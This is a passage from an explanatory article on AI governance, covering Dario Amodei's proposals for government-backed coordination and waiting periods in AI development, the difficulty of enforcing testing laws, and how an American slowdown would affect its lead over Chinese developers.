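Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* adds that he wants governments to help organize the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. An exemption would have to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss when to train a model could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. A law avoids most of this problem because each company obeys the government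 and needs no agreement with its rivals. But laws are slow to pass, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Even a binding law can be hard to enforce. Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a legal duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also expects that a company trying to game a risk report would succeed. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy California's law, alongside its own scaling policy.

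Evaluators inside a company could more easily check whether it had observed a waiting period than whether its written claim that a model is safe was true. They would need records of when training ended and which models staff used for which work. But according to Mowshowitz, companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to give such access. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, and compares his proposal to the compulsory standards for aircraft and medicines.

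### The lead over China

The US government's main objection to a slowdown is that China would take the lead. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the US and China had agreed the previous week on a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump did not want to cooperate much further, because "we're leading".

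A large lead is also a reason to think that the United States has time to take some care. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. For Mowshowitz, the most important measure is how soon Chinese developers could push the frontier forward themselves. He believes the lead is larger by that measure and leaves room for reasonable precautions.

A common rule that slowed American developers slightly need not end their lead over Chinese developers soon, but a severe one could end it within a few years. Suppose that Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones do now. If the rule slowed the Americans to 90% of that speed, a six-month lead would last five years. If it slowed them to 75%, the lead would last two. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because there would be less to copy, and it would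 shrink faster if China sped up.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. That is at least as long as the longest American lead over China he reports, and up to four times the shortest. If only American developers waited that long, China could reach the critical level first. Gaining the extra time would therefore require slowing Chinese developers too, either by agreement or by limiting what they can use.

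Amodei supports tighter export controls on advanced chips, limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres, and stronger protection against the theft of models, while also seeking an agreement with China on safety. These aims can conflict, because controls that preserve the American lead make it safer for American developers to slow down on their own but also give China a reason to distrust proposals for a joint slowdown. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, denounced his September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".
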